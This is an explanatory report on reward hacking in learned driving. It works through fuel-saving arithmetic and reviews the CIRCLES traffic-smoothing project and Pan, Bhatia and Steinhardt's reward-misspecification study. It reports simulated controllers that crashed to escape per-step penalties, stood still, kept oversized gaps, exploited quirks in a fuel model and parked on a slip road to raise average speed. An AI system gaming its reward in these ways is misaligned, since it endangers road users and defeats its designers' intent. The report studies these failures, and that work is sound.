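# Self-driving cars that break safety rules to save fuel: proxy rewards and side constraints in learned driving

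## What does it mean to train a car by reward, and what is a side constraint?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, usually in a simulator, a function scores each action, and training shifts the software towards actions that score well. Engineers use it, among other methods, to teach cars to drive. Its best-known weakness is that training raises the score even when the score leaves out something the engineers care about, such as a traffic rule.

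Suppose a car's only score is distance travelled per litre of fuel. It is doing 50 km/h towards a junction when the light turns red. If it stops, the brakes turn its kinetic energy into heat, the engine burns fuel while idling, and pulling away burns more. If running the red light doesn't affect the score, driving through an empty junction scores higher than stopping, and with enough practice the software will learn to do it. This thought experiment is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

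The car's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it turns what it observes into an action. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The *reward* is the number the learner receives at each step. (Distance per litre is a ratio over a whole trip, so a designer would more likely pay so much per metre and charge so much per millilitre.) The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

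G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a low γ makes the car give less weight to later rewards. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over everything the traffic might do. A crash that happens one time in ten thousand therefore lowers that average by one ten-thousandth of its penalty.

Distance per litre is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designers want, which was presumably a cheap trip that also obeys red lights. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores well on the stated reward through behaviour its designers did not intend, and they have recorded many cases in video games and simulated robots. Saving fuel is a *secondary goal* here, meaning that the designers want it to give way to safety and the law. But the reward is a single number,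 and it does not reflect that ranking unless somebody builds it in.

### The weights are prices

Working rewards have more than one term. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms they found in the driving literature into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed simply add the terms up, which puts safety on a par with progress. Others give each term a weight. *Eco-driving*, which means choosing speed and acceleration so as to use less energy for a trip, needs a fifth term, and the sum then reads:

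r = w(safety)·r(safety) + w(progress)·r(progress) + w(comfort)·r(comfort) + w(rules)·r(rules) + w(energy)·r(energy)

The fifth term is an addition to their formula. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the rewards they examined consistently overlooked fuel and cost, so the problem of the fuel-saving car applies more to eco-driving research than to most published driving rewards.

The individual reward terms are fairly crude. The simplest safety term is a fixed negative number for a collision and zero otherwise, so a low-speed scrape gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One refinement makes the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed at impact. Another penalizes the car whenever the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course) falls below a threshold. The progress term is often just the distance covered or the speed in the current step.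 Comfort terms penalize hard acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and rule terms reward keeping to the lane or penalize speeding.

Suppose the reward gives 1 point for each millilitre of fuel saved and deducts 30 points for running a red light. The designer has then made running a red light worth 30 ml of fuel, very possibly without noticing. If stopping and starting again uses 20 ml in a small car, the car waits. If it uses 40 ml in a loaded van, the van drives through, even though nobody wrote a rule allowing vans to run red lights. Every pair of terms in the reward has an exchange rate like this, so choosing weights for five terms sets ten exchange rates.

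Designers mostly set the weights by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that there is no intuitive guideline for balancing them, and that the best weights may change with the context or the manoeuvre. The main alternative is to infer weights from recordings of expert drivers, which takes a lot of computation and varied data. None of the publications they reviewed strictly enforced the speed limit. The rewards that dealt with speeding penalized it by degree, so a little speeding brought only a small penalty.

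### A penalty can be outbid

A *penalty* is a negative term in the reward, such as the 30 points above, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A *side constraint* is a limit on how the car may pursue a goal, and it holds no matter how much breaking it would advance that goal. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for rights, which he saw as limits on what anyone may do rather than goals to maximise. Pomona College's *Nozick on rights* gives the example of a sheriff who, on this view, may not execute one innocent person even to save ten.

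Under a side constraint, the van's policy chooses the most fuel-efficient way of driving among those that stop at the line. It can still save fuel, for instance by lifting off the accelerator earlier, but running the light is never an option, even when a heavier load makes stopping use more fuel.

A large enough penalty would produce the same driving as a side constraint, but only while no gain from breaking the rule exceeds it, so the designer has to know the possible gains in advance. A side constraint that banned any risk of collision would keep the car parked, since, as Abouelazm and colleagues observe, risk rises as soon as the car moves off. A workable constraint therefore has to limit how likely or how frequent collisions are. The designer can build such a limit into the learning by using a *constrained Markov decision process*, a learning problem that maximises reward while keeping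 one or more separately counted costs below set limits. Alternatively, the designer can leave the learning unchanged and add a *safety filter*, a component outside the learned policy that replaces or corrects actions it classifies as unsafe.

### Safe is not the same as legal

Meeting a safety constraint such as "do not collide" does not guarantee meeting a legal one such as "stop at the line on red, even if the crossing is empty". Even the crude fuel reward gives a car some reason to avoid crashes, because a wrecked car covers no more distance. But it gives the car no reason to stop at a red light when the junction is empty. Adding a collision penalty, however large, does not help, because there is nobody to collide with. A car can also drive lawfully but unsafely, for example by entering a junction on green in the path of somebody who is running a red light. Abouelazm and colleagues also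 keep traffic rules apart from safety, because the law changes with the situation.

A company may also argue that safety and traffic rules conflict. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has asked for exemptions from European rules to offer it there. In its supporting evidence, the *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla asks that FSD be allowed in certain cases to exceed the speed limit it has detected so that it can match surrounding traffic. Tesla drew 708 random European samples in which the system was over the limit and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median of the cars around it. That is decent evidence that FSD keeps to the flow of traffic, but the comparison does not test whether exceeding the limit was any safer than obeying it. If a designer decides that some rules may yield to others, the car needs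 an order of priority. A set of driving rules with such an order for cases of conflict is called a *rulebook*.

### How much of today's driving software learns from reward?

Real self-driving cars are trained by reward less than the thought experiment might suggest, but more than they were a few years ago. Engineers usually start with *imitation learning*, in which they record human drivers and train a network to reproduce what the drivers did. This method uses no reward, so the car isn't rewarded for saving fuel. At red lights it copies the recorded drivers' behavior, good or bad. The drawback is that small errors build up, because a slight drift from the middle of the lane puts the car in a position that the recordings rarely contain, where it drives worse and drifts further.

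Reward is mostly used to repair a driving policy that has already been trained by imitation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which one network turns camera images and other inputs into a planned path. It describes a first stage of imitation, which gives basic competence, and a second stage of "post-training", which includes reinforcement learning as one major family of methods. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same order and warns that the second stage can make the policy drift.

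In simulation, the gains from that second stage can be large. On one long-route test in the CARLA simulator, the earlier imitation-trained methods compared in *CLEAR* (2026) failed every route, and policies improved markedly on all measures once the researchers added reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* (2026) goes further by replacing the human trajectories that the planner learns from. A driver trained by reward in simulation produces the examples, and a camera-only network learns from them, although human demonstrations still seed the simulated worlds. According to Yang and colleagues, tests on real vehicles are scarce and hard to compare.

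Their survey also contains a small, real example of the red-light problem. Researchers often use a benchmark's score as the reward. The score of NAVSIM, the default benchmark for much recent work, originally combined collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Only the extended version added traffic lights. A policy trained on the original score gets no direct reward for stopping at a red light. It probably stops anyway, because it started from human driving and training methods commonly keep it close to that starting point, but this is a different kind of protection from having the rule in the reward. Yang and colleagues add that researchers usually tune the weights by hand, and that a combined score may rise because the policy exploits an easy component while its overall driving gets no better.

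For cars that the public can ride in or buy, the evidence is mostly what the companies choose to publish about themselves. Tesla used to rely on hand-written driving commands. According to Fortune (2025), it switched to a single end-to-end network in 2024, first for city driving and then fully at the end of September. In its European submission, Tesla describes the network as imitating good human driving and lists traffic rules among the things that emerge from this learning. It also states that the resulting system is incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation.

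Tesla trains its cars by reward as well as by imitation. In April 2026, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) carried release notes in which Tesla announced an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. The full notes, in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals, and better stopping at yellow lights after training on hard examples from customers' cars. So at least some behaviour at traffic lights now comes from the reward stage. Tesla says version 15, which began to reach customers on 21 November 2026, upgrades every part of the end-to-end network; *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the driver must still watch the road at all times.

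Waymo, which runs driverless cars, also uses reward. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes training its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties, and says it once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. Unlike Tesla, Waymo also describes an explicit legal check on board the car. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer compares every path the driving network proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks one. In this report's terms, the layer is a safety filter that includes legal rules. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it also draws on reinforcement learning, so the system that checks these explicit limits is itself at least partly learned.

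Tesla's release notes and Waymo's two posts show that both companies now train by reward. They do not give the terms of the reward or their weights, so an outsider cannot tell from them what either car would give up for a quicker or cheaper trip. None of them mentions energy use, and they offer no evidence that cars on the road today run red lights to save fuel.

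## Why would saving fuel give a car a reason to break traffic rules?

Whether a fuel term could teach a car to run a red light depends first on how much fuel a stop uses. We can make a fair estimate from the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. For a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), this is about 145 kJ. A litre of petrol contains about 32 MJ. If the engine and transmission turn 25% of that into motion, each millilitre delivers 8 kJ, so getting back to 50 km/h after a stop takes about 18 ml.

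Idling at the light raises the real figure, while lifting off the accelerator early lowers it, because the car then covers the last stretch of road using kinetic energy that the brakes would otherwise turn into heat. Fuel use rises in proportion to mass, so a 3,000 kg van needs about 36 ml, and with the square of speed, so the 1,500 kg car needs about 72 ml after a stop from 100 km/h.

At 2 euros a litre, 18 ml of fuel costs less than 4 cents, and few people would run a red light to save that. But training has no threshold below which a saving doesn't count, so a car rewarded only for fuel economy has a reason to run the light even for 18 ml.

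### Crossing fast saves more than creeping

A car that slows from 50 to 10 km/h and rolls through a stop sign keeps only 4% of its kinetic energy, which saves 0.7 ml of fuel compared with a full stop. At 25 km/h it keeps 25% (4.5 ml), and at 40 km/h it keeps 64% (almost 12 ml). Saving fuel is therefore a very weak reason to creep through a stop sign, but a much stronger reason to go through without slowing. The familiar slow rolling stop, which Tesla's cars also used to make, probably has more to do with saving time.

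The same arithmetic applies to a late amber. Suppose the light turns amber for three seconds when the car is 50 m from the line and doing 50 km/h. The car can stop with ordinary braking, but stopping uses an extra 18 ml of fuel. If it holds its speed, it uses no extra fuel and reaches the line 0.6 seconds after the light has turned red. It could also accelerate to cross on amber, but that would take it to about 70 km/h and use about 17 ml extra, though coasting afterwards would recover some of that. So a reward for energy alone favours running the red at a steady 50 km/h over either stopping or accelerating.

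Electric cars have a weaker incentive because they slow down mainly by using the motor as a generator, which charges the battery. If 65% of the kinetic energy is stored in the battery and returned to the wheels, a stop from 50 km/h loses about 51 kJ, though the true share depends on the car and on how hard it brakes. The petrol car's 18 ml of fuel contains about 580 kJ, eleven times as much, because its engine wastes three quarters of the energy and its brakes waste the rest. The electric car still saves some energy by not stopping, but a much smaller penalty would outweigh that saving.

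### Other behaviours that save energy

On a motorway there are few stops to avoid, but a car uses much of its energy pushing air aside, and it meets less air resistance close behind another car. Michaelian and Browand (2000), in *Field Experiments Demonstrate Fuel Savings for Close-Following*, measured the effect with Buick saloons on reserved motorway lanes near San Diego. Computers steered the cars and kept them 3 to 6 m apart at 97 km/h. The last car in a line used about 7% less fuel than it did alone, cars in the middle used about 10% less, and even the leader saved 3% to 4%. One of the Buicks used 97 ml per kilometre on its own, so a 7% saving is about 7 ml per kilometre. At that rate, less than 3 km of tailgating saves as much fuel as skipping one stop from 50 km/h. A car travelling at 97 km/h covers 6 m in about 0.2 seconds. A human driver couldn't react in that time, and following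 so closely breaks the rule that a driver must leave room to stop.

A car can get much of the saving from further back. Tadakuma, Doi and colleagues (2011), in *Aerodynamic Drag Reduction in Vehicle-Platoon Driving*, tested a saloon 30 m behind a microbus at 90 km/h and found 30% less drag, which corresponds to 5% better fuel economy. That gap is 1.2 seconds, short of the two seconds that driving instructors usually recommend. *On road fuel economy increase by trailing at a safe distance* reports gains of 6.5% to 9% for a box truck trailing another by three to six vehicle lengths. In *Fuel Saving Achieved in the Field Test of Two Tandem Trucks*, the rear truck saved 10% at 10 m, and 10% to 12% at gaps of 3 to 10 m. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2018) gives an overall saving of 5.2% to 7.8% for a line of three trucks 17 to 43 m apart. These tests used different vehicles, so the results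 don't form a single curve, but they suggest that closing up from a moderate gap to a dangerous one gains only a few percentage points. If the reward has no term for the gap, that gain is enough to give the car a reason to follow too closely.

An energy objective can also reward braking late or too little. If the car in front has slowed to turn off, it will probably soon be gone, and a following car that waits may not need to brake at all. Braking from 50 to 30 km/h and speeding up again would use about 12 ml of fuel. If the road does not clear, the result is a hard stop or a collision, and if the obstacle is a pedestrian on a crossing, the car has broken its duty to give way. Late braking saves fuel only when braking may turn out to be unnecessary. If a stop is certain, the car uses the least fuel by lifting off the accelerator early and rolling.

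Driving slowly saves energy too, because air drag grows with the square of speed. Slowing down further keeps saving energy until idling losses, lights and heating outweigh the gain. A car driving at 50 km/h on a road meant for 100 uses less fuel but holds up the traffic behind it, which many traffic codes forbid. The slow car's score does not include the fuel other drivers burn to overtake it.

In the extreme case, the car does not move at all. If the reward only subtracts points for fuel, a car with its engine off scores zero, which is better than any trip, even if the car is stopped in a live lane. Rewarding distance solves this only if the reward is large enough. At 1 point per millilitre, the Buick loses points on every motorway kilometre unless the progress term adds more than 97. Controllers trained in simulation have learned to stand still for related reasons.

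An energy objective usually discourages speeding. CBS News' *Cops* cites a government estimate that every 5 mph above 60 mph is like paying another 30 cents per gallon, or about 7% more at the average American petrol price of $4.07 a gallon at the time. If a trained car speeds, the cause is more likely to be a term that rewards progress or saving time.

### Hypermiling

Human drivers have tried several of these tricks. Wayne Gerdes, an American driver who has set many mileage records, coined the word "hypermiling" for fuel-saving driving techniques. In Scientific American's *You, Too, Can Be a Hypermiler*, he says drivers can beat their car's official rating by 20% to 40%. His simple steps are lawful and include driving more slowly, accelerating gently and removing unused cargo racks. He also recommends installing a gauge that shows fuel efficiency from moment to moment, which trains the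 driver much as a reward trains a policy.

Some drivers went further and took risks to save fuel. *Don't Tailgate Big Trucks to Save Gas, ATA and FMCSA Warn* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007) reported that the American Trucking Associations had warned about websites that recommended "drafting", or driving in a lorry's slipstream. The Auto Channel (2008) published a similar warning from AAA, the American motoring club. Its list of dangerous techniques included tailgating large vehicles, rolling through stop signs, coasting in neutral or with the engine off, and driving at erratic speeds. A Connecticut state trooper told CBS News that all of the techniques were illegal and caused accidents. Gerdes replied that his method did not include rolling through stop signs or driving right behind lorries.

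These reports are warnings and anecdotes, without figures for how many people drove this way or how much fuel they saved. Still, they are decent evidence that chasing a mileage figure tempts some people to tailgate and roll through stop signs. None of the reports lists running red lights as a technique, although by the arithmetic above, crossing at full speed saves about 25 times as much as a rolling stop at 10 km/h. Presumably hypermilers also care about crashes and fines, which a reward for fuel alone leaves out.

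### Arriving on green

A car can lawfully save much of the same fuel by slowing down early and reaching the light after it has turned green. The car needs to know when the light will change, which some traffic signals can broadcast by radio. It then divides the distance to the stop line by the time until green and drives at that speed.

*Energy Optimized Green Light Assist in Varying Traffic Scenarios Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kolms, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compared this simple formula with a learned policy in simulation. Electric cars with regenerative braking drove along a single lane towards a light 5 km away, and each set-up was run 1,000 times. With no other traffic, the formula cut energy use from 154.4 to 132.7 watt-hours per kilometre, while the learned policy cut it only to 141.7. In a stream of 20 cars, where ordinary driving used 127.0, the formula cut energy use only to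 119.7 because it doesn't account for the cars ahead. The learned policy cut it to 98.0, a saving of 23%, at almost the same average speed (50.8 km/h instead of 51.7).

With one other car on the road, though, the learner used 19% less fuel while its average speed fell from 80.5 to 65.3 km/h, so much of the saving probably came from driving slowly. The controlled car was always last in line, so it could not delay other cars. The simulation also had no speed limit before the light, which makes the savings larger than they would be on most real roads.

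Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, applied the idea to whole cities. The MIT-led team simulated about a million traffic scenarios at more than 6,000 junctions with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and trained policies to control the cars' acceleration. When every car drove this way, carbon emissions at junctions fell by between 11% (San Francisco) and 22% (Atlanta). When one car in ten did, the cities still got 25% to 50% of that benefit, because drivers behind a car that drives smoothly have to drive smoothly too. In the 21 earlier studies the team cites, the average reduction was 17%, but results in the literature range from 2% to 56%, and most studies covered only a few junctions.

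The researchers made sure the savings did not come from obstructing traffic by reverting to ordinary driving, and counting no benefit, wherever a learned policy would have let fewer cars through a junction. They also checked safety at 100 junctions and found that, by standard measures such as time to collision, the learned driving was about as safe as human driving. These measures come from the same simulation, in which pedestrians and cyclists always obey the rules. In MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions* (2025), senior author Cathy Wu cautions that eco-driving could cause human drivers to behave unexpectedly and that its effects on safety need more research.

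The reward in this study encouraged speed and penalised emissions and being nearly at a standstill, but it had no term for running a red light. The standstill penalty discourages a car from parking to save fuel, but it also adds to the penalty for waiting at a red light, which strengthens the incentive to run it. Presumably the simulator kept the cars behind the line on red, rather than anything they had learned from the reward.

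### When there is no smooth lawful way through

Arriving on green lowers the gain from running the light, because the lawful approach now uses less fuel. How far it lowers it depends on how early the car knows about the signal. Jayawardana and colleagues assumed that cars could receive the signal's timing from up to 750 m away. For a 1,500 kg petrol car doing 50 km/h, the earlier arithmetic gives these rough figures, which treat the change of speed as instant:

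| Distance to the line | Time until green | Speed that arrives on green | Fuel to get back to 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 m | 60 s | 45 km/h | 3 ml |
| 200 m | 20 s | 36 km/h | 9 ml |
| 60 m | 20 s | 11 km/h | 17 ml |

The last column is also roughly what the car would save by driving through on red at full speed. That saving is 3 ml at 750 m and 17 ml at 60 m, where arriving on green uses barely less fuel than stopping. The city simulations fit this pattern. When every car took part, the length of the approach lane was more strongly linked to the savings than any of the other eight road, traffic and weather factors compared. San Francisco has short blocks, which may be why it gained least.

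The car does not always get early warning, because the signal may not broadcast its timing, a queue may hide the line, or a pedestrian may step out. In those cases the car has to brake, and breaking the rule would again save most of the 18 ml. At a stop sign, the law requires a full stop however early the car sees the sign. Rolling up gently saves some fuel on the approach, but the car still needs about 18 ml to get back to 50 km/h.

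## What did controllers trained to save energy or smooth traffic do?

Learned controllers have shown several of the behaviours expected from the arithmetic, mostly in simulation. The fullest record comes from CIRCLES, an American research project on stop-and-go traffic. In dense motorway traffic, when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and eventually a driver further back stops. The slowdown travels backwards along the road as a wave, and every car it reaches burns fuel getting back up to speed. A car that keeps a larger gap can ease off instead of braking, which weakens the wave for the cars behind it. The project's general goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

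Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that sets a car's acceleration directly, and tested it in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the project's history, including the versions that failed and the one that ran on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. In the road version, the network only adjusted the settings of the car's cruise control.

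### What the reward paid for

The simulator had a single lane. A lead car replayed a drive that the team had recorded on Interstate 24, the learning car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The network received the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and a recommended speed based on traffic reports about three minutes old. During training it chose an acceleration once a second, between −3 and +1.5 metres per second squared (m/s²). Each training run lasted 50 seconds, and the reward at each step was:

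r = −0.06·E − 0.02·a² − 0.6·L − 0.005·(h/v)

E is fuel consumption, averaged over the learning car and the 24 cars behind it. The learning car's acceleration is a, so the second term penalises both hard braking and hard acceleration. L is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is outside an allowed range, and 0 otherwise. The last term divides the gap h by the speed v, which gives the gap in seconds. It applies only when the gap is over 10 m and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s.

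With these coefficients, the controller loses 0.18 points for the hardest braking available, 0.01 for a two-second gap, and 0.6 for leaving the allowed range. The project's energy models measure fuel in grams per second, and the Buick in the tailgating experiment burned roughly 2 grams per second at motorway speed. If E has the same unit, a step in which all 25 cars burned no fuel would save only about 0.12 points. In that case, the fuel saved in one step can't outweigh the range penalty, though savings spread over many later steps still could. The formula has no term for collisions, which the team left to an automatic override.

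### Stopping, gaps and crashes

Lichtlé and colleagues added the last two terms because a car can minimise energy and acceleration by stopping, or by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap. Jang and colleagues call stopping the "degenerate energy-optimal solution". Counting the fuel of the cars behind does not remove the problem, because on a single lane they have to stop too, and 25 idling cars burn less fuel per second than 25 moving ones. A 50-second run also ends long before any unfinished trips affect the score.

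The team reached its final design after several failures. Jang and colleagues list five versions, with the change in miles per gallon (mpg) for all the simulated traffic:

| Version | What the reward counted | What the simulated cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel and acceleration, both subtracted | Crashed; opened large gaps |
| 2 | The same, plus 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside the limits | Still crashed and opened large gaps; most controllers made mpg worse |
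| 3 | The fuel of 25 cars instead of one | No crashes or stopping; mpg up 20%; kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | The same, plus a small charge for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% |
| 5 (used on the road) | The fuel of 25 cars, acceleration, departures from the recommended speed, and gaps outside the limits | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% |

In the first version, the simulated cars lost points at every step, and Jang and colleagues write that the cars crashed "in order to avoid penalties". Presumably a crash ended the run. If a car loses 0.2 points per step and 40 steps remain, crashing now avoids a loss of 8 points. By contrast, the car in the opening thought experiment gained points for distance, so crashing would have made it miss out on future points.

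The extra point per step in version 2 makes it worthwhile to stay on the road only if the other terms subtract less than 1 point per step, and the cars kept crashing. The crashes stopped in version 3, but the team had counted the fuel of the whole line of cars, lengthened the runs and given the network a record of the leading car's recent speeds all at once, so the results don't show which change stopped them. The policy still kept the largest gap the limits allowed until the team penalized the gap itself.

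This is good evidence that an energy reward can make crashing the best policy in a simulator, especially because the engineers were reporting on their own design. But they give no crash rates, and version 1 did not penalize the learner for a simulated crash.

The fuel model needed similar care, because a realistic model of one car includes jumps in fuel use where the gearbox shifts, and an optimiser can exploit them. In a sidebar to the deployment paper, Nour Khoudari and Benjamin Seibold show that under such a model, constantly varying the speed uses less fuel than holding it steady. That might save a little fuel in that particular car, but it works against smoothing traffic, and other cars shift gear at other speeds. The project therefore used a smoothed model in which steady driving uses the least fuel.

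A designer can also avoid the standing-still problem by changing how the reward counts fuel. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, reward distance covered per unit of fuel, so a stationary car gets nothing from the fuel term. They also reward keeping a suitable gap, penalise short times to collision and jerky driving, and deduct 50 points for a crash. The penalty for speeding grows with how far the car exceeds the limit, and at 10% over it is only 0.01 before weighting.

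Kumar and colleagues simulated cars following traffic recorded on a real motorway. Compared with a standard model of human driving, the learned policy improved fuel efficiency by 29% above 50 km/h and by 2% below it, and they report no loss of safety. A reward can evidently include an energy term without making a car drive dangerously, provided it also includes the other terms and the designer weights them sensibly.

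### The automatic override

In the simulations of Lichtlé and colleagues, two fixed rules could override the network. The first made the car accelerate if the gap ahead exceeded both 120 m and the distance the car would travel in six seconds at its current speed. The second was a simple safety filter. If a modified time to collision fell to 6 seconds, the car braked at 3 m/s², the hardest braking the simulation allowed.

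The ordinary time to collision divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing. Two cars that are both doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) are not closing at all, so a rule based on it would never act, even with 1 m between them. The team therefore exaggerated the speed of the following car:

closing speed = v·(1 + 4/30) + 1 − (speed of the car ahead)

At 30 m/s this gives 35 − 30 = 5 m/s, and six seconds at 5 m/s is 30 m, so the override brakes whenever the gap is 30 m or less. At that speed, 30 m is a one-second gap, half the usual recommendation, so a car can follow too closely without triggering the override.

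A 30 m gap is also too short for some emergencies. At 3 m/s² a car needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 m, so the car behind has only 105 m, including the gap. The override can handle a stop-and-go wave, which the team built it for, but at this braking limit it could not prevent a collision with a car making an emergency stop. Both papers mention that the real vehicles had further safety systems.

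The override also affects what the network learns, because a policy gains little from keeping its distance if the override reliably intervenes in time. The 0.6-point penalty applies whenever either rule takes over, which discourages the policy from relying on them.

### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the trained controller on six recorded drives that were not used in training. Each simulation had 200 cars, and the controller drove 4% of them. With no lane changes, fuel economy across all the traffic improved by 4% on a drive with mostly free-flowing traffic and by 20% on the one with the most stop-and-go waves. When the controller drove 10% of the cars, the improvement ranged from 7% to 29%. Most of the benefit came from what the car could sense for itself. On the drive with the worst waves, removing the recommended speed lowered the gain only from 20% to 17%.

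On a real motorway, other drivers move into large gaps. With lane changes allowed and 4% of the cars controlled, the gains ranged from 6% to 15%. The 15% gain came on the drive with the worst traffic waves, along with a 5% loss of throughput, the number of cars passing a given point in a given time. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through. The reward has no term for throughput, and the gap penalty is only a rough substitute. A fuel-saving policy may therefore delay drivers further back, and the reward does not count that delay.

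The cruise-control version gave a clearer example of saving fuel by driving slowly. The team trained one network for low speeds and another for high speeds, and tested both in free-flowing traffic. Depending on which version of the speed recommendations it received, the low-speed network cut fuel use per mile by 25% to 29%, but traffic moved 28% to 34% more slowly. The network slowed down even though its reward penalised departures from the recommended speed. The team used it only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and switched to the other network above that. The combined controller saved 17% to 23% of fuel in a simulated stop-and-go wave, about 3% in a bottleneck and nothing in free-flowing traffic.

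### What happened on Interstate 24

The controller used on the road had much less freedom than the ones that had crashed in simulation. It chose a cruise-control speed and one of three gap settings, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and the Nissan Rogue's own cruise control carried them out. The team had removed the distance to the car ahead from the controller's inputs so that it would work on more types of car, but this also left it unable to choose a 5 m gap. Further rules kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph (32 and 117 km/h), and no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the previous second. Each car also had a human driver.

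The test ran from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. More than 80 cars used their ordinary cruise control on Monday, and bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 used it on Friday. The server that supplied the recommended speeds was down for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Each morning, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks.

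Jang and colleagues give no percentage for the fuel saved on the road because they could not know how the same traffic would have behaved without their cars. Traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the obvious baseline day, Tuesday, was wet. Instead, they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Those close behind varied less in speed and burned less fuel on average. In the slower traffic on Friday, a statistical measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 m behind.

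Smoothing should produce this pattern, but the fuel result is weaker than it seems. The team compared how much fuel vehicles burned per second, and vehicles close behind a controlled car were also driving more slowly. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it uses just as much per kilometre, so part of the difference could appear without any smoothing. The fuel figures are also estimated from the camera tracks, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* notes that the project's results depend heavily on the accuracy of its energy models.

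Controlled cars also made up less of the traffic than in the simulations, where their share was 4% or more. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which describes a hand-written controller from the same week of tests, puts their expected share on the road at 1% to 3%. The road test supports the claim that learned controllers can calm traffic, though Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The test was not designed to find out whether a controller would break a rule to save fuel, and the cruise control left the network few ways to do so.

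### Parking on the slip road

The CIRCLES engineers wrote bad rewards by accident, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote them on purpose for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took four simulated tasks (motorway traffic, pandemic response, insulin dosing and a video game), gave each a true reward for what the designer wants, and trained policies on nine proxy rewards that were wrong in some way. Four of the nine concerned traffic, where the true reward was for short journeys with little acceleration.

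"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts mistakes in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights, for example by penalizing acceleration too little. A proxy can also use the wrong concept, such as average speed when the designer cares about journey time. Or it can have the wrong scope, for example by measuring speed only near a junction and missing the queues elsewhere.

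The best-known result is from the case in which the reward measured the wrong concept. The policy controlled some of the cars joining a busy motorway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their journeys.

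An example with invented figures shows how keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the last car merges and everybody then drives at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stays put and the others drive at 100 km/h, the average across all 20 cars is 95 km/h. Average journey time would favour merging, because the car on the slip road would otherwise never finish its journey.

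Stopping increased the reward here because it helped other cars go faster, whereas in the CIRCLES work it did so by saving fuel. The reward here had nothing to do with energy. The result was a traffic failure without a collision, and because the simulation did not model traffic law, it does not establish an offence.

The effect of network size makes this result worrying. In three of the four traffic cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and the drop came suddenly at a certain size. The reward was wrong from the start, but it did no visible harm until a network was capable enough to exploit it. A team that had tested only a small network would have seen its cars merge properly and had no warning. The networks were tiny by current standards (the trusted small network in the merging case had four hidden units), so we can't infer anything about today's driving systems from the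 sizes at which behaviour changed.

In the fourth traffic case, the proxy penalised acceleration too lightly, but policies of every size still did well on the true reward. Pan and colleagues treat acceleration as a stand-in for carbon emissions. Perhaps quick journeys through that traffic needed little hard acceleration anyway. Penalising lane changes too lightly, which is also a misweighting, did cause harm. So a wrong weight does not always lead to bad behaviour, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. The harmless proxy also gave energy too little weight relative to journey time, the reverse of the fuel-saving car's reward, which gives energy too much weight relative to everything else.

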